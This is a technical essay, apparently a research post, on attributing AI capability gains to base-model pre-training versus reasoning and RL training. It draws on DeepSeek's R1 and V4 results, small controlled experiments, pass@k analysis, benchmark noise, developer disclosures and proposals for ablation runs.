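One comparison in *DeepSeek-V4* does isolate the bases, because DeepSeek tested them before post-training. In its internal evaluations, V4-Flash-Base beat V3.2-Base on most benchmarks. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token times the number of tokens:

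V3-Base: 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 5.5 × 10²³

V4-Flash-Base: 13 billion × 32 trillion = 4.2 × 10²³.

By this estimate, V4-Flash-Base took about a quarter less compute than V3-Base, the ancestor of V3.2-Base, yet performed better. Better data, architecture or training methods must explain the improvement. An analyst who judged the new base by compute alone would expect it to be worse, and so would give reasoning training too much credit for V4-Flash's scores.

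V4-Flash and V4-Pro also show how far extra thinking can make up for a smaller base. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, but still trails on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks. Because the two models share a general recipe, comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of the base than comparing models from different generations.

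Giving V3.2 and V4 the same number of tokens would not give them the same amount of computation. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, although it uses more parameters. The rule that computation is about 2 × N × T leaves out attention, which accounts for most of the computation in very long texts.

### What changed at each step

| Step | Base model | Reasoning training | Thinking tokens | What the step can show |
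|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base to R1-Zero | Same | Reinforcement learning added | About 500 to 9,000 | Total effect of reinforcement learning on this base |
| R1-Zero to R1 | Same | Supervised examples and general tasks added | Free to change | Effect of the whole recipe, and roughly of each stage |
| R1 to R1-0528 | Probably the same | More compute, better algorithms | 12,000 to 23,000 on AIME 2025 | Joint effect of training and thinking |
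| R1-0528 to V3.1 | More training on long documents | Thinking and non-thinking modes combined, more tool use | Probably fewer | Only the combined effect |
| V3.1, thinking off to on | Same | Same | More | Effect of thinking after reasoning training |
| V3.1-Terminus to V3.2-Exp | New attention method | Has to match for a clean test | Have to be counted | Effect of the attention method, if the training matches |
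| V3.2 to V4 | New size, data, architecture and optimiser | Specialists merged into one model | Larger budgets possible | Only the combined effect, apart from the tests of the bases |

Two of these steps let us attribute a gain to a single cause with few reservations. Going from V3-Base to R1-Zero shows the effect of reinforcement learning, and turning thinking on or in V3.1 shows the effect of thinking. The stages of R1 are the next best evidence because they share a base, although each stage changed the data as well as the method. If DeepSeek kept the same base for R1-0528, its gains can be attributed to reasoning training and thinking together.

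### Gaps in the recipe

Even the step to R1-Zero isn't fully reproducible, because the training questions matter and Guo and colleagues don't provide them in the paper. They promise to release the data but print "xxx" where the address should be. Their description of the data also doesn't match the reported training. They report 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total, and say this was 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but their table lists about 80,000 reasoning questions and 66,000 general ones. R1-Zero may have had a larger set than the one in the table. Without the questions, nobody outside DeepSeek can check how closely they resemble AIME problems.

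DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with the tests, including about six million mathematics documents from the pre-training data. Its filter looked for matching runs of ten words, so it would miss a paraphrased problem, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

A more basic limit on the R1-Zero result is the base model's training data. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add synthetic text to V3-Base's training data, but some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base was trained on a significant amount of reasoning text, which gave reinforcement learning plausible solutions to select from. The 62-point gain is therefore the effect of reinforcement learning on a base already trained on such text, and a base without that training might have gained less.

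V3-Base's training text can't have included reasoning from o1, because the model's knowledge ends in July 2024 and o1 came out in September. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematics model released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the chat version of the same model. Reinforcement learning can therefore help without any examples from earlier reasoning models.

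Later bases don't have this protection. R1's reasoning has been freely available since January 2025, and a base trained on newer web pages may have absorbed some of it. Even a small amount could matter. The 800,000 examples for R1-Dev3 averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is 0.03% of the amount of text used to pre-train V3, but training V3-Base on these examples after pre-training raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 78.1%. The same text scattered through pre-training would probably have a weaker effect. But if a developer included it in mid-training, reasoning that an earlier model had learned through reinforcement learning would be attributed to the new base.

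### Whether the results carry over to closed models

R1-Zero makes the usual account of o1 more plausible. It shows that reinforcement learning on an unchanged base can raise AIME scores as much as they rose from GPT-4o to o1, at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. OpenAI didn't need a better base to get o1's gain, though it may still have had one.

The sizes of the effects apply less well to other labs' models. R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as much compute as training its base model, while xAI's chart for Grok 4 shows about equal compute for the two stages. DeepSeek also concentrated on problems with short, checkable answers. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 scored only 7.2 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, so R1's small gain on that benchmark is poor evidence of how much reinforcement learning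 improved o3.

More training doesn't always lead to longer answers either. R1-Zero and R1-0528 both improved while writing more, but OpenAI reports better results with fewer tokens for GPT-5.5 and its successors. V3.1 may also have improved while writing less. Developers can choose to reward short answers, which R1-Zero's training did not do.

V4 is the closest parallel to GPT-5.5 and later models, where the base changed too. DeepSeek changed V4's base and reasoning training together, as OpenAI may have done with its models, whereas R1 was trained from a known base. Outsiders can test the published networks in any way they like, but to learn what V4's post-training would have done for V3-Base, someone would have to train V3-Base with it.

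## Training experiments that change one factor at a time

Training V3-Base again with V4's recipe would cost far more than most researchers can spend. Small models are cheap enough for this kind of experiment, and several groups have used them to change either the base model or the reinforcement learning while keeping the other fixed.

### The same reinforcement learning on different bases

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026), Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled all of their models' training data. The models have 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic word problems generated by a program. The program creates a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Problems with more arithmetic operations are harder. Since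 the program sets both the story and the number of operations, the researchers know exactly which stories and difficulties are new to a model. They count an answer as correct only if the steps are also right.

One of their experiments varies how much of a base model's training text consists of an unfamiliar kind of story. Each base model trains on 10 billion tokens, mostly familiar stories with 2 to 20 operations. A small share of the text, different for each model, consists of unfamiliar stories with only two operations. Every model then gets the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half familiar and half unfamiliar. The measure is pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

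When unfamiliar stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the gains from RL did not carry over to them. At 1%, the same RL worked even on unfamiliar stories with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. This is direct evidence that the effect of reasoning training depends on the base model. The 0.1% and 1% base models differ in less than a hundredth of their training text. A closed developer could make a change that small without any outsider noticing, and the resulting gain would appear to come from RL.

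The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained other base models only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised single-attempt scores but not pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base models could solve only occasionally.

They also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. Models trained with 20% of it for RL had the best single-attempt scores on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while those trained with 80% did better on problems with 15 to 20. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. So the stage that seems to deserve more credit depends on how hard the test is relative to what the base model has already learned.

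### Varying the base and the RL compute together

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, changed both factors at once. They used chess, where a program can check every move. Their models learned to predict moves from human games, then studied written-out lines of play, and finally got RL on puzzles. The researchers ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, and found that this formula fits the results:

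score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

L is the pre-training loss, which, like OpenAI's log-perplexity, is lower for a better base. C is the RL compute, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. g rose with the number of pre-training tokens (the correlation with the logarithm of that number was 0.84) and, more weakly, with model size. If the base and the RL had independent effects, g would have been the same for every base.

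Suppose an old base model scores 20% and a new one scores 30% with the same RL compute, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 3 points to the old base's score and 6 to the new one's. With 100 times the RL compute, the old base reaches 26% and the new one 42%. Changing both the base and the RL compute therefore raises the score from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points. The extra RL compute accounts for 6 of those points (27%) if the developer adds it to the old base, and 12 (55%) if the developer adds it to the new one.

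Pre-training loss also predicted the score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at high. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in text when they applied RL to 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. If this also holds for large models, OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are more informative about its reasoning models than they seem, because a better base model would raise both the starting score and the gain from RL.

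The chess results also suggest that developers who divide their budgets well will make attribution harder. As the total budget for a model with 20 million parameters grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%, while the amount of pre-training also grew. A developer who follows this advice increases both from one generation to the next, so a trend across its models can't separate their effects. The advice is not settled, because *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives a best share for RL that rises at first and then falls.

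"The same RL compute" is ambiguous when the base models differ in size. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a fixed amount of compute allows fewer practice attempts and fewer updates for a larger model. An experimenter can therefore match the compute or the number of attempts, but not both.

### What sets the returns to RL compute

Ord's estimate of the returns to RL rests on training curves from one company. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how much such a curve depends on the method. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps they measured accuracy on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training, and they fitted an S-curve to the results:

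s = s₀ + (A − s₀) / (1 + (M / C)^q)

Here s is the accuracy after RL compute C, and s₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows, M is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and q sets how steep the curve is.

The researchers combined the best choices they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half and had a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the kind of curve analysts usually fit to pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same points.

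With the fitted steepness of 1.7, a tenfold increase in compute centred on M brings 75% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase brings 12%. The gain from ten times more RL therefore depends heavily on where a model is on its curve, even if the method stays the same.

Changing the training method can change the ceiling. In the researchers' starting recipe, the software that generated attempts and the software that trained the model computed slightly different token probabilities. Using more precise numbers in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised it considerably. Larger batches and longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards or how to run generation and training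 in parallel, mostly affected how fast the model reached its ceiling.

How much each of these choices helps depends on the others. The precision fix added 9 points in one recipe, but when Khatri and colleagues removed it from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well. The fix helped again when they trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model.

That makes it harder to assume that a return measured for one developer or generation will hold for another. The uncorrected recipe would not have reached 61% with any amount of compute. The base model also matters, since Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

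Predictions can also become unreliable soon after the data end. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions remained reliable for mathematics but were less so for coding and planning.

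### New ability or easier access to an old one

RL might teach a model to solve problems that its base could never solve, or it might make the model more likely to produce solutions that were already within the base's reach. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p in each attempt, then for that problem

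pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

RL can raise a model's pass@k at k = 1 and lower it at large k. For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model usually solves both problems within 128 attempts.

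*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with RL-trained versions of the same models, using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts per problem (k). The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a training run done for the paper, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

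Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since it gets 128 attempts at each question and the answers are short numbers. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same crossing in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

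Two models given the same number of attempts, k, may not use the same number of tokens. If RL makes the attempts longer, the trained model uses more computation at the same k, and the base model's lead would be larger at matched tokens.

RL still produced the pass@1 gain. A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time needs about 15 attempts for an 80% chance of at least one correct answer, and the user also needs a way to recognise it. Programmers with good tests may have one, but people with a mathematics question usually don't, and majority voting helped GPT-4o very little. On Yue and colleagues' tests, though, the ability to solve the problems came from pre-training, and RL made the model solve them reliably.

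Other researchers report gains that repeated sampling from the base model doesn't recover. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. On mathematics tests, pass@1024 fell more often than it rose. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, an earlier 16,000-GPU-hour project whose developers reported new solution strategies in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

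The results with generated arithmetic problems may reconcile these findings. RL raised pass@128 only where pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard but solvable. Mathematics tests leave little room for improvement when the base model can already solve most of the problems, so a study that uses only such tests will tend to find that RL adds nothing new.

But a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that RL created an ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 0.5% per attempt, pass@1024 for that problem rises from about 10% to over 99%, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. Cheng and colleagues also compared solution strategies and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used one that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, because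 a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 attempts.

Shen and colleagues studied RL in chess, where they could estimate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, hardly improved with RL in the larger models and benefited more from extra pre-training. An analyst who scores single attempts will therefore give RL more credit than one who scores the best of 16, even for the same models and puzzles.

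Adding a teacher to RL training makes it harder to tell whether RL caused a gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek bases. Its method has a teacher guide the model on problems near or beyond what the base can solve, then uses RL to consolidate what the model learned. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation from a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve, so the gain at k = 256 may come from the teacher's guidance rather than RL.

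### Gains with uninformative rewards

In one experiment, RL with randomly assigned rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so the result casts doubt on the usual explanation of RL, that the model learns from being told which answers are right.

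Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model. Researchers disagree about the cause:

- RL algorithms limit how far one update can change the model. With random rewards, this limit may favour what the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason by writing code, which works well on these problems.
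- Qwen may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with useless rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers.
- The bias from the update limit may be too small to matter. Researchers who hold this view attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model and report some in models outside the Qwen family.

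The starting model matters under any of these explanations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two starting models on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another test, the input was a string of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string was accompanied by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

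RL still caused the 21.4-point gain in the counterfactual sense, since the model would not have made it without the training. But the gain is a poor guide to what RL would do for another base model or on new questions. A run with random rewards works like a placebo group in a drug trial. Only the 7.7-point difference between the two runs depends on the model learning which answers are right. The R1-Zero experiment had no such control, though Qwen's result may not apply to DeepSeek's much larger base model.

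### Weak baselines and noisy scores

A base model can also score badly because of the prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one of the random-reward studies left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format. Suppose a base model scores 50% with an unfamiliar prompt and 65% with its usual one, and the trained model scores 79% with either. The gain from RL is then 29 points when measured with the unfamiliar prompt and 14 with the usual one. The extra 15 points come from the model getting used to the unfamiliar prompt, and using the usual prompt would have produced them without training.

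Published models are also hard to compare because their developers test them in different ways. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists the settings behind the AIME 2024 scores of open-weight reasoning models. The developers used different testing software, numbers of attempts and limits on output length. They also used different values for temperature and top-p, two settings that control how randomly a model picks each token.

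The number of attempts matters a lot on such a short exam. If a model has probability p of solving each of n questions, the standard deviation of its score in one run is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 AIME questions, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 12.9 points. This is the worst case for a model that averages 50%, because questions it always or never solves add no noise. A five-point gain on AIME from a single run of each model is therefore weak evidence that the training had any effect. Averaging 64 attempts, as DeepSeek did for one of its distilled models, reduces the standard deviation of a model's score from 9.1 points to 1.1.

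To measure how much results vary between training runs, researchers have to train the model again, not just repeat the test. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times and concluded that differences in the ceiling of less than about 2 points could be due to chance. Few developers could afford to repeat a leading model's training to find its margin of error.

### How far the results carry over

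The experiments are well controlled because they are small and narrow, which also limits what they can show about commercial models.

| Study | Largest model given RL | Amount of RL | Tasks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million parameters | 200,000 samples in most runs | Generated arithmetic problems |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 billion | 1,000 to 5,000 steps in chess | Chess puzzles, mathematics |
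| Cheng and colleagues | 14 billion | 200 to 350 steps | Mathematics, some code |
| Khatri and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout (16 experts, labelled 17B) | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours | Mathematics, some code |

ScaleRL's longest run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, but on newer chips and with a far smaller model. No published experiment varies the base model and the training recipe at the scale of Grok 4, whose RL compute appears to have matched its pre-training compute. Shen and colleagues' formula describes the part of the curve where scores are still rising, so it can't be extended to models far past that part.

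The focus on mathematics is a problem even for models of similar size. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the same mathematics training. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

The models in these experiments also worked without a harness that searches the web, edits files or carries memory through a long project. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of repeated interaction with an environment may be one reason RL added so little that was new. A model that runs a program and reads the error message gets information its base never had and can use it in its next attempt, which independent samples from the base can't do. The experiments give good reason to expect that the base and the RL interact in agents such as GPT-5.5 in Codex, but they can't show how large the effect of either is in those agents.

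## What developers disclose, and what would make attribution possible

Developers of commercial models already have most of the data that researchers produce by experimenting on small models. They know which base model they started from, how much compute each stage of training used and how scores changed during training, but they publish very little of this information.

### What the documents contain

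The training section of the GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, has only two substantive paragraphs. OpenAI lists three sources of data (the public internet, business partners, and users and trainers) and describes how it filters the data. It then says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Almost every sentence also applies to OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, so the section doesn't help readers work out what changed.

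In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, but gives no figure for training compute.

| Date | Document | What the developer disclosed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek's paper on R1 | Name and weights of the base, GPU hours for each stage | The training questions |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's documents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cut-off dates of the training data, scores with thinking on and off | Which base it used, compute |
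| July 2025 | xAI's launch video for Grok 4 | Ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute | Units, scores during training |
| November 2025 | Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro | That it did not modify an earlier model | Compute |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 | That reinforcement learning trained the reasoning | Which base it used, compute for either stage |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's essay on perplexity | Quality of its base models since GPT-3.5 | Anything about reasoning training |

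Developers publish more about token use, but usually as an average or a percentage saving. ARC Prize, not the model's developer, published the fullest record of one model run in two harnesses.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. In its 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before, and training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. It is hard to tell how much of the fall in the average reflects companies disclosing less, because the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI since the previous edition.

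### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring useful figures. Under Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the design of the training process and the computing resources used for training. The compute figure doesn't have to be broken down by training stage. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, but the public can't. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents, which leaves out training compute.

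The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a form on which developers report the total compute, a general description of the training stages, and whether the model modifies a previously released one. The last item leaves an important gap, because companies such as OpenAI don't release their base models. Two generations could share a base, and the developer could truthfully list no earlier model for either.

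California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so it combines quantities that must be separated to attribute gains. Developers have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but neither has to include the amount of compute used. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also concerns safety plans and incident reports rather than why scores improve.

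EU regulators could therefore learn a model's total training compute, and perhaps request more information, but researchers and customers still have to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

The most useful voluntary disclosure for attribution is the series of log-perplexities in Pachocki's essay. If a network gives the correct next token probability pᵢ at position i of a test text with n tokens, then

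log-perplexity L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's 0.99 corresponds to 37% and GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%. The model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If the base models were that similar, this is the best public evidence yet that the gains of o1, o3 and GPT-5 did not come from a better base model.

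But pre-training may have improved somewhat during the flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it rises when each token contains more text, even if the network predicts the text equally well. With 5% more text per token, a network as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91 × 1.05 = 0.96 instead of 0.91. A newer model that scored 0.91 would then have a better base than GPT-4, and readers of the chart would credit post-training with too much of the improvement.

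A developer can also use an advance in pre-training to reach the old log-perplexity with a smaller network. Each token then takes less compute, so the same amount of compute allows more attempts in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning for customers. The chart would show no progress in the base model, even though improvements to it had made these gains possible.

On thezvi's reading of the figures, the base models started to improve again with GPT-5.3, which counts against press reports that GPT-5.5 had the first new base since GPT-4.5. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the test text is OpenAI's own code, and mid-training on more code could lower the log-perplexity without a new pre-training run. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same on this test, so reasoning training, longer thinking and better tools are the likelier causes where GPT-5.5 does much better than GPT-4.5.

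### Why the bases improved in 2026

Cotra, Denain and their colleague fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity and estimated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. At the later rate it falls by 0.12 in nine months, compared with 0.07 in three years at the earlier rate. A gain between two OpenAI models from 2026 is therefore much more likely to include a contribution from the base model than a gain between two from 2024.

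There is a separate dispute about why the base models improved. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the timing has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and GPT-5.5's new base, with two years of research behind it, arrived close to the bend in the curve. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is longer than the three to four months that outsiders usually estimate for a very large training run. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but treats this as the default explanation. Pachocki largely agrees in a footnote, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI contributed to the design of the most recent models.

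The bend may be less sharp than it looks. Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits the test text is small.

Microsoft then measured its own MAI-2 Base on the same text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft put in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. This allows a new kind of comparison, between finished models whose bases are about equally good by a common measure. If Sol does much better on some test, the later training, the thinking or the harness is more likely to be the cause. But the measure may favour OpenAI, whose models could have seen more code in the company's own style, and MAI-2 Base could then be the better base for other kinds of text.

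For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which removes the dependence on token length:

bits per byte = L × (tokens in the text / bytes in the text) / ln 2.

Companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

### OpenAI's report on research acceleration

OpenAI's other publication from that month, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, helps much less with attribution. It measures how OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives some of the figures. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. Between March and October, the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

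These figures concern the speed of research, and as TechRadar notes, more activity doesn't establish faster scientific progress. An agent that saves a researcher three days may have helped improve pre-training, reinforcement learning or the harness. The report also covers a capability index called OpenAI ECI, but that is another outcome to explain, like a benchmark score. OpenAI would have to publish the training inputs alongside the index before anyone could divide that outcome between causes.

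### What developers could publish without training anything

The simplest useful disclosure is one sentence on whether the base model changed. It would settle whether the base model is a confound, which analysts now have to guess. Published accounts of o3's base model conflict. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* treats GPT-4o as the foundation of o1, o3 and o4-mini, while Ho and Berg thought that OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

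Guesses about Anthropic's models are based on even less evidence. On a chart from METR's study of Anthropic, two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) infers from this that the models in each pair are different checkpoints of one pre-trained network. Pre-training explains none of the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 index points within each pair if this inference is right, but could explain all of it if the inference is wrong.

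A developer should say whether a new model started from the same base weights as its predecessor, continued training them (and on how many tokens), or trained a new base from scratch. A yes or no on whether the base changed would be too coarse for a case like DeepSeek's V3.1, whose base had extra mid-training.

Rerunning the old model in the new harness requires only the computation for the test. It gives f(B₀, R₀, T, H₁), and the difference between this score and the new model's no longer includes the effect of the harness. Outsiders can do this only when the developer publishes its harness. The rerun must also use the current version of the test, because otherwise a gain from a repaired task could be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol has no such score, and a single rerun would supply it.

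If developers published scores at every effort level, with the tokens used on each task, readers could account for differences in how much the models think. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch post, claims that Sol outperforms earlier models with fewer tokens. If so, comparing scores without matching tokens understates the gain, but the claim doesn't show by how much. Suppose an old model scores 60% with 10,000 tokens and 70% with 40,000, and its successor scores 72% with 20,000. Comparing their best scores gives a gain of 2 points. If the old model's score rises with the logarithm of its tokens, it would score 65% with 20,000, so the gain at matched tokens is 7 points.

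Developers should disclose more than average token counts, because a model can use fewer tokens than its predecessor on easy tasks and more on hard ones. The counts should include hidden reasoning and every parallel attempt, even discarded ones. Developers already bill by the token, so they have these counts.

A breakdown of compute by training stage would show where the developer increased it. Suppose pre-training the old model took 1 unit of compute and its reinforcement learning took 0.1, while the new model took 5.5 units in total. The developer might have kept pre-training at 1 and used 4.5 for reinforcement learning, 45 times as much as before, or it might have multiplied both by five. Total compute, which Annex XI requires developers to report, is the same in both cases.

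A split by stage would be particularly useful for periods when several inputs grew at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities sped up when reasoning models arrived, but that inference compute, reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all increased within the same few months. Three of its four indices showed acceleration. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Researchers could test that idea if developers disclosed how much reinforcement learning compute they spent on each type of task.

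Even a complete account of compute wouldn't show how much of a benchmark gain came from compute, because methods and data also improve between generations. It would rule out some explanations, but the rest would still have to be measured.

### Checkpoints and one extra training run

Developers save copies of a model during training, and scores for those copies would show how performance changed between the base and the final model, including how much the new reasoning training added. Scores and token counts would be useful from the end of pre-training, the end of mid-training and several stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published much of this for R1. The base model would need worked examples in its prompt to show it the answer format.

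Checkpoints still can't show how the new base would have scored with the old reasoning training. To find out, the developer has to train the new base with the old RL recipe. This ablation (a run in which one component goes back to its old version) supplies the missing combination f(B₁, R₀). Suppose the old system scores 50%, the new one 70%, and the new base with the old recipe 62%. Then the new base added 12 points under the old recipe, and the new recipe added 8 points on the new base.

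It may also take less compute than expected. Suppose pre-training and the new reinforcement learning each took 1 unit of compute, and the old recipe took 0.1. Running the old recipe on the new base then adds about 5% to the training compute, or 10% if each token takes twice as much compute in the new network. Running the new recipe on the old base adds about 50% if the two networks use the same compute per token. If that second run scored 55%, the new recipe would add only 5 points to the old base, and the new base would add 15 points under the new recipe. The first run alone gives one valid answer, and doing both would also measure the interaction between base and recipe.

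"The old recipe" needs a definition, because a larger network makes fewer attempts with the same compute. A developer asking what the new base contributed would more naturally hold the problems and the number of attempts fixed, rather than the compute. If the full ablation is too expensive, the developer could run it on smaller versions of both models, though the base and the recipe may interact differently at the larger scale.

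### Objections and possible answers

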